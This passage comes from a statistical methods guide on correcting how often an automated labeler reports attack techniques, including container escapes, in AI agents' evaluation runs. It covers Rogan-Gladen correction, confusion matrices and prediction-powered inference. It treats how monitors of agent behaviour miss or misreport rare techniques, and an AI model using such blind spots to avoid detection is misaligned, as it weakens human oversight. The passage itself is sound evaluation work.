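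This bound doesn't rule out a rare technique. In a collection of 50,000 actions, 1% is 500 actions. If agents escaped from a container in five of the 50,000, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including an escape. The bound also doesn't limit how many techniques are missing, since the 500 actions could all show the same technique or could show dozens. Labeling 3,000 actions would lower the bound to 0.1%, which is still 50 actions. If a particular technique matters, searching the transcripts for its typical commands is a better use of the experts' time.

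The sample should also cover many runs. With ten actions per run and a within-run correlation of 0.1, 300 actions provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

### Correcting the share of runs that use a technique

Evaluators often report the percentage of runs in which agents used a technique. How far off the labeler's percentage is depends on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that the labeler reports the technique in a run that uses it, which is recall for whole runs. Specificity is the chance that it doesn't report the technique in a run that doesn't use it.

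The standard correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a short derivation. Let π be the true share of runs that use the technique and p the share the labeler reports. The labeler's reports come from runs that use the technique and from false alarms in the others:

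p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.90. If the labeler reports a technique in 30% of runs, the corrected share is 0.20 / 0.75, or 26.7%. If it reports a technique in 8% of runs, the corrected share is −0.02 / 0.75, or −2.7%.

A negative share is impossible. The estimate falls below zero because a labeler with this specificity would report the technique in about 10% of runs even if no agent used it, which is more than the observed 8%. All of the observed reports could therefore be false alarms, and these labels aren't enough to distinguish a rare technique from an absent one. The true specificity may also be higher than 0.90.

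Negative estimates are common, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. Some researchers replace them with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. This is harmless for one technique, but it makes a sum over many techniques too high. If 100 unused techniques have estimates scattered around zero, replacing the negative ones leaves only the positive errors in the total.

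The formula can also correct the average number of techniques per run, because that average is the sum of the shares for all techniques. If 200 techniques are possible and the labeler has the same error rates for each,

true average = (reported average − 200 × (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the earlier runs of 100 actions, the labeler reported an average of 37.1 techniques, with a specificity of about 0.905 and a sensitivity of almost 1. Subtracting the expected false positives leaves 18.1, and dividing that by 0.905 gives 20, the true number. But the result depends heavily on the specificity estimate. An estimate of 0.92 would give 23 techniques, and 0.89 would give 17. The formula also doesn't identify which 20 of the 37 reported techniques are real.

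The error rates and the share have to be measured on the same unit. The labeler in this example has a specificity of 99.9% for single actions, but only about 90% for runs of 100 actions. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checks the work of customer transaction agents, acknowledges such a mismatch. It combined the model's recall for types of failure with the share of conversation turns the model flagged, so its correction is only a rough illustration.

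The formula can't correct one case in the same study, where the model flagged nothing in a batch and its recall was only about 0.2. If a labeler never reports a technique, experts have to read some of the runs to find out whether the agents didn't use it or the labeler can't recognize it.

### Techniques that the labeler confuses

When a labeler regularly mistakes one technique for another, correcting each technique's count separately ignores useful information, because an action missing from one count is often wrongly included in the other. A confusion matrix records how often the labeler gives each label to actions of each true type. This invented example covers file transfers that are either downloads (T1105) or uploads (T1048).

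| Labeler's answer | True downloads | True uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 90% | 30% |
| Upload | 10% | 70% |

Suppose the labeler reports 600 downloads and 400 uploads. If D and U are the true numbers, then

0.9D + 0.3U = 600
0.1D + 0.7U = 400.

The solution is 500 of each. With more techniques, the same calculation multiplies the list of reported counts by the inverse of the matrix.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction in a simulation where a judge gave each of 1,000 papers one of six review scores. Another 200 papers with known scores were used to estimate the matrix. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250. The correction removed most of this bias, bringing the estimate to about 265, but it raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 papers.

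A full matrix for the 227 Enterprise techniques in ATT&CK v20 would have more than 51,000 entries, far too many to estimate from expert labels, so the method is practical only for small groups of techniques that the labeler often confuses. It can also produce shares that are negative or don't add up to 100%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies, including clipping and rescaling the results or finding the best fit among valid shares only. Actions with two correct labels need a category of their own, such as "download and upload".

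### Including uncertainty in the error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and a small set of expert-labeled runs can leave them very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and n is the number of runs the labeler processed. Experts found the technique in m₁ of the runs they checked and didn't find it in m₀.

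Suppose the labeler processed 400 runs, and experts checked 40 runs with the technique and 60 without it. For the observed 30%, the corrected share is 26.7%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 37%. Treating the error rates as exact would give an interval of 21% to 33%, which is much too narrow. For the observed 8%, the interval runs from below zero to about 8%. The evaluator can conclude that agents probably used the technique in no more than about 8% of runs, but cannot conclude that they used it at all.

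Much of the uncertainty in a corrected figure can come from measuring error rates on a small sample. Edwards and colleagues estimated how common HIV was among 225 pregnant people, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for test error lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the estimate of specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

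When a technique is uncommon, experts should therefore check many runs that don't use it. At these error rates, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the work calls for labeling about twice as many runs without the technique as with it when the observed share is 30%, and about nine times as many when it is 8%. The evaluator must not choose runs by whether the labeler reported the technique, because that would make the labeler's sensitivity look too high.

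The variance formula assumes that the observations are independent. If the evaluator measures a share of actions instead of runs, errors within a run will often repeat. Resampling whole runs takes this into account:

1. Draw runs at random from the full set, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recalculate the observed share.
2. Do the same with the expert-labeled runs, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity.
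3. Apply the correction to these new values.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar procedure to estimate how often reviewers make similar comments. It resamples whole papers rather than pairs of comments and redraws the error rates each time.

Resampling can understate uncertainty in small samples. If the labeler was right in all 30 checked runs without the technique, every resample gives a specificity of 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against resampling intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Lee and colleagues adjust the variance formula by adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error to each group of checked cases, which changes 30 out of 30 to 31 out of 32. In their simulations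 with 200 human labels, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Resampling is also unsuitable for the total number of different techniques across runs. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the runs, so a technique found in only one run is missing from about 37% of the resamples, which makes the resampled totals lower than the original. The checked list and the bound on omissions are more reliable for such totals.

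### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. It takes the labeler's average over the unchecked runs and subtracts its average error in a random sample that experts have checked:

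estimate = labeler's share in unchecked runs − (labeler's share in checked runs − experts' share in checked runs).

Suppose the labeler reports a technique in 30% of 1,000 unchecked runs. In another 100 runs, experts find the technique in 27, while the labeler reports it in 30, with seven false alarms and four misses. The labeler's rate is three percentage points too high in the checked runs, so subtracting three points from 30% gives an estimate of 27% for all runs.

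A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine labels a weight that depends on how closely they follow the human ones. If the labeler is useless, the weight falls toward zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In this example, the best weight is about 0.65. All four methods in the table estimate 27%, but their precision differs.

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| The experts' 100 labels alone | ±8.7 points |
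| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.2 points |

With PPI++, the 100 expert labels are as informative as about 195 would be on their own. The Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly worse here than using the expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven language models as judges (models that grade the output of other models) on a set of chatbot comparisons. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

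However, prediction-powered inference requires the checked runs to be a random sample of the runs being measured. If experts checked an older set in which agents used the technique more often, the estimate is biased. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works in that case if the labeler's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. PPI++ is generally the better choice when an evaluator can label a fresh random sample, and Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the expert labels come from an earlier set of runs.

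Arawjo's software for these methods does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between machine and human labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation in the example above is 0.54.

Technique counts need correction even when the labeler agrees closely with experts. Arawjo describes a language-model judge that had "substantial" agreement with people but whose uncorrected scores would have produced a false research finding. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of false findings was often highest when agreement was almost perfect.

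### When correction fails

Correcting a count with the wrong error rates can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Scripted tests can give the wrong rates because each test is much shorter than an agent's run and leaves fewer chances for false labels. Suppose specificity is 0.99 on scripted tests and 0.90 on agents' runs, with a sensitivity of 0.85. Using the specificity from scripted tests would change the observed 30% to 34.5%, which is further from the true share of 26.7% than the uncorrected figure is.

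If no expert-labeled agent runs are available, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates. With specificity between 0.88 and 0.95, the corrected figure for the observed 30% is between 25% and 31%. This range is only as good as the assumptions behind it, but it shows uncertainty that a single borrowed error rate would leave out.

The labeler's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose agents C and D both use a technique in 20% of runs, and sensitivity is 0.85 for both. Specificity is 0.90 for C but 0.80 for D, whose long explanations cause more false positives. The labeler assigns the technique to 25% of C's runs and 33% of D's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with C's error rates, C's becomes 20%, which is right, but D's becomes 31%, so the false gap between the agents grows from 8 points to almost 11.

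Fiedler (2026) found a more extreme case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a language-model judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better on Qwen's. Rogan–Gladen corrections with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate human labels put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

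Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and the difference between models. A value near zero means the labeler provides almost no information, and a clear difference means the models can't share a correction. For technique labels, each agent needs its own checked runs, ideally of the same length as the runs in the comparison.

Many techniques have too few examples for any of these formulas. If experts find a technique in five runs and the labeler catches four of them, the labeler's sensitivity for that technique could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Grouping similar techniques provides more data, but it helps only if the labeler recognizes each of them about equally well.

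For rare techniques, checking every report by hand is usually better. In the earlier example of container escapes, a reviewer could find the eight correct reports among the 102 by reading just over a hundred cited actions. This check would not recover the two escapes that the labeler missed.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they can only estimate what the experts would have found. Experts who disagree about when to assign a label such as Valid Accounts (T1078) will get different corrected shares, and more data won't remove the difference. If a written rule doesn't settle the disagreement, the evaluator can run the correction separately with each expert's labels and report both results. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces methods that epidemiologists use when no test is fully reliable. But these methods typically need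 assumptions about how the errors of different tests are related, and different language models often make the same errors.
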